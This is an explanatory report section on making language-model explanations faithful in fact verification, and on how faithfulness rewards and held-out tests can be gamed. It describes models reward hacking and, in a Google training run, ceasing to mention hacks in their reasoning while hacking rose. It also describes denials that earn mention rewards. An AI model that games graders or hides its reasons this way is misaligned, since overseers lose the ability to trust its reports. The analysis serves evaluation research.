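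The results for hints are identical to three decimal places for supervised training and reinforcement learning, and the best score on the held-out datasets is 0.691 for both. The scores measure different outputs, so a coincidence is unlikely, and some of the figures may be copying errors. The supervised figures are more doubtful because the paper's abstract gives 0.664 and 0.691 as results of reinforcement learning.

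Supervised training taught the models to detect whether a factor had influenced their answers, but not to state that influence in their explanations. When asked to explain an answer, these models often gave a generic response, such as saying that the word did not affect the decision. This is probably in part because the yes-or-no question names the factor, while a model writing an explanation has to pick it out from the rest of the input. Supervised training also gave the models no practice in writing explanations. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, made the models somewhat better at the yes-or-no question too.

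The training transferred well to new datasets but poorly to new kinds of factor. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints (about 59% agreement). Training on hints did not help it with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer to new kinds of factor in its tests. Cheah and colleagues think Llama's result suggests that it learned part of a general rule to disclose whatever changed its answer. But it is one positive result among several negative ones, and they say they can't explain why the models differed.

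### What the checks for gaming leave open

A model can sometimes earn a reward in a way its developers did not intend. Cheah and colleagues checked whether the model was copying large parts of the question so that the inserted word was bound to appear. They measured how many of an explanation's words also occurred in the question, and found no significant increase where the explanation correctly mentioned an influential factor. They also checked whether the model was writing less to avoid unnecessary mentions. Explanations did get shorter, especially those that didn't mention the factor. Short explanations can be faithful, but they may leave out context that a reader needs to judge the answer.

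Neither check can rule out that training changed the model's decisions along with its explanations. The same parameters produce both, and the researchers determined only once, before training, which factors influenced the model's decisions. If a hint changed the model's answer then, training rewards explanations that mention the hint. By the end of training, the hint may no longer influence the model's answer, even though the model still cites it.

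How much this matters depends on which decisions the final evaluation used, and the paper describes them in two ways. One passage refers to the trained model's current decisions. In that case, some of the improvement may have come from decisions drifting towards the old influence labels, as Cheah and colleagues acknowledge. Another passage says the evaluation used decisions collected before training, in which case an explanation could score well by describing what the model used to do. The researchers did not measure how far the decisions drifted, or whether the models became less accurate at the tasks.

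Word matching counts a denial as a mention, so if the word *secretly* influenced the answer, the model would also earn the reward for the false explanation "the word *secretly* did not affect my answer."

The reward also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If the model estimates that a factor mattered with probability $p$, its expected reward is $p$ for mentioning the factor and $1 - p$ for leaving it out, so its best policy is to mention only factors that more likely than not changed the answer. An auditor might well want to hear about a factor with a 40% chance of having changed the answer. If the reward counted a miss as four times as bad as an unnecessary mention, the threshold would fall from 50% to 20%.

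Balanced data also makes the task easier than it would be in practice. Assuming equal error rates again, Llama's score of 0.536 for random words means that it mentions about 77% of influential words and 23% of the others. If only 1.4% of insertions were influential, as for Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, fewer than one in twenty of the words Llama mentions would have changed its answer.

### Revising explanations without retraining

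Changing a model's parameters is expensive, and the developer of a fact-checking system may not be able to do it. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, leave the model as it is and have it revise its explanations. The model first gives an answer $y$ to an input $x$ and writes an explanation $e^0$. It then receives feedback $f$ and writes a new version:

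$$e^r = M(x, y, e^{r-1}, f).$$

Here $M$ is the model and $r$ is the round number, up to three. The answer stays fixed throughout, so these explanations are post-hoc.

Wang and Atanasova compared two kinds of feedback. In one, the model criticises its previous explanation in ordinary sentences. In the other, it receives a list of the five input words that mattered most for its answer. They obtained the list by asking the model to score the words, by using gradients, or by using attention weights. For the last two, the score of a word $w$ is

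$$\text{score}(w) = \sum_{i \in w} \sum_{j \in y} |a_{ij}|,$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the contribution of input token $i$ to answer token $j$. The absolute values prevent positive and negative contributions from cancelling out.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Falcon, all with fewer than ten billion parameters, on 1,000 examples each from ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI. For the counterfactual test, GPT wrote 20 variants of each example by inserting an adjective or adverb. When an insertion changed the answer, the initial explanation left out the inserted word in 54.81% of cases. The best method, feedback from attention weights, reduced this to 36.02%.

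This is a substantial improvement for a method that needs no training, but the counterfactual test counts only omissions. A model that includes all five listed words in its explanation may score better while also mentioning more irrelevant words, which Cheah and colleagues' reward would penalise. A fair comparison of the two methods would require the rate of irrelevant mentions for both.

Wang and Atanasova argue that a model is in the best position to assess its own explanations because only the model has access to its internal reasoning. Their best result only weakly supports this, because the list of words was calculated from the model's attention weights, not taken from anything the model wrote about itself. The calculation also requires access to those weights, which companies that sell models through an interface usually don't provide.

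A revised explanation can also include the influential words but misdescribe their role. For the Magic Johnson claim, a shortcut model's list would include "did" and "not", and the model might then write, "The claim says Johnson did not play for the Lakers, but he spent 13 seasons there."

### When training hides the reasons

Training can also make explanations less faithful. Google observed this in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Models in training sometimes reward hack, which means they get a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that Google penalised reward hacking, and in this run accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage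 quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to hacking in the written reasoning | down 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had become more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions. Dragan and Popa cite this case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

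Training may discourage such admissions even without a penalty aimed at them. Developers often add a KL penalty, which keeps a model's outputs close to those of the original model. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found that these penalties can cause unfaithful chains of thought. One possible reason is that the original model rarely writes about exploiting a grader. If the hack earns the same reward either way, the model incurs a smaller penalty for writing ordinary-looking reasoning than for describing the hack.

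The same thing could happen in fact verification if reviewers gave low ratings to explanations like "refuted, because the claim contains *did not*". The model could improve its ratings by writing about the evidence while still using the shortcut. The developer should correct the verdicts rather than the explanations, because a model that no longer depends on a cue doesn't have to disclose it. One way to do this is to reweight the training claims, as Schuster and colleagues did. Cheah and colleagues describe a related method by Chua and colleagues, who trained models to be less affected by biasing cues in the prompt.

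Cheah and colleagues' reward also acts on the text of the explanation, but unlike with Google's accidental penalty, the model loses the reward if it leaves out a factor that changed its answer. This protection covers only factors that the researchers insert. The model gets no reward for mentioning an untested shortcut, and because the training favours shorter explanations, it may even teach the model to leave the shortcut out.

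### What to hold out

Once a faithfulness score has been used as a training reward, it is no longer independent evidence of faithfulness, because the model may have learned to raise the score without explaining more faithfully. The developer needs tests that were not used in training. Testing on new claims alone is not enough, since the models in Cheah and colleagues' experiments did well on new datasets but poorly on new kinds of factor.

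A developer who trains a fact-verification model by inserting single words into claims should therefore keep some kinds of change out of training and use them only for testing. These could include hints about a source's reputation, negations, and contrary evidence like that in Symmetric FEVER. At least one test should use a shortcut the model learned from its training data, such as the one based on "did not", because inserted factors may be easier to recognise than shortcuts the model already uses. The proportion of influential factors in the test should also match the proportion in actual use.

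The test should also detect mentions differently from training. If word matching determined the reward, people or another model should read the test explanations and decide whether they present the factor as a reason, so that a false denial doesn't count as a disclosure. It would also help to include a test that doesn't rely on mentions, such as whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's verdict on a related claim.

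For all of these tests, the developer should rerun the trained model to see which factors now change its verdicts, and report its accuracy alongside the faithfulness score. Otherwise a model could appear more faithful because its verdicts had become worse or stopped responding to the evidence.

Held-out tests also lose their value with repeated use. If a developer trains twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best result on a held-out test, that result will probably be too high, even though no version trained on the test. At least one test should stay unused until the developer has chosen the final version.
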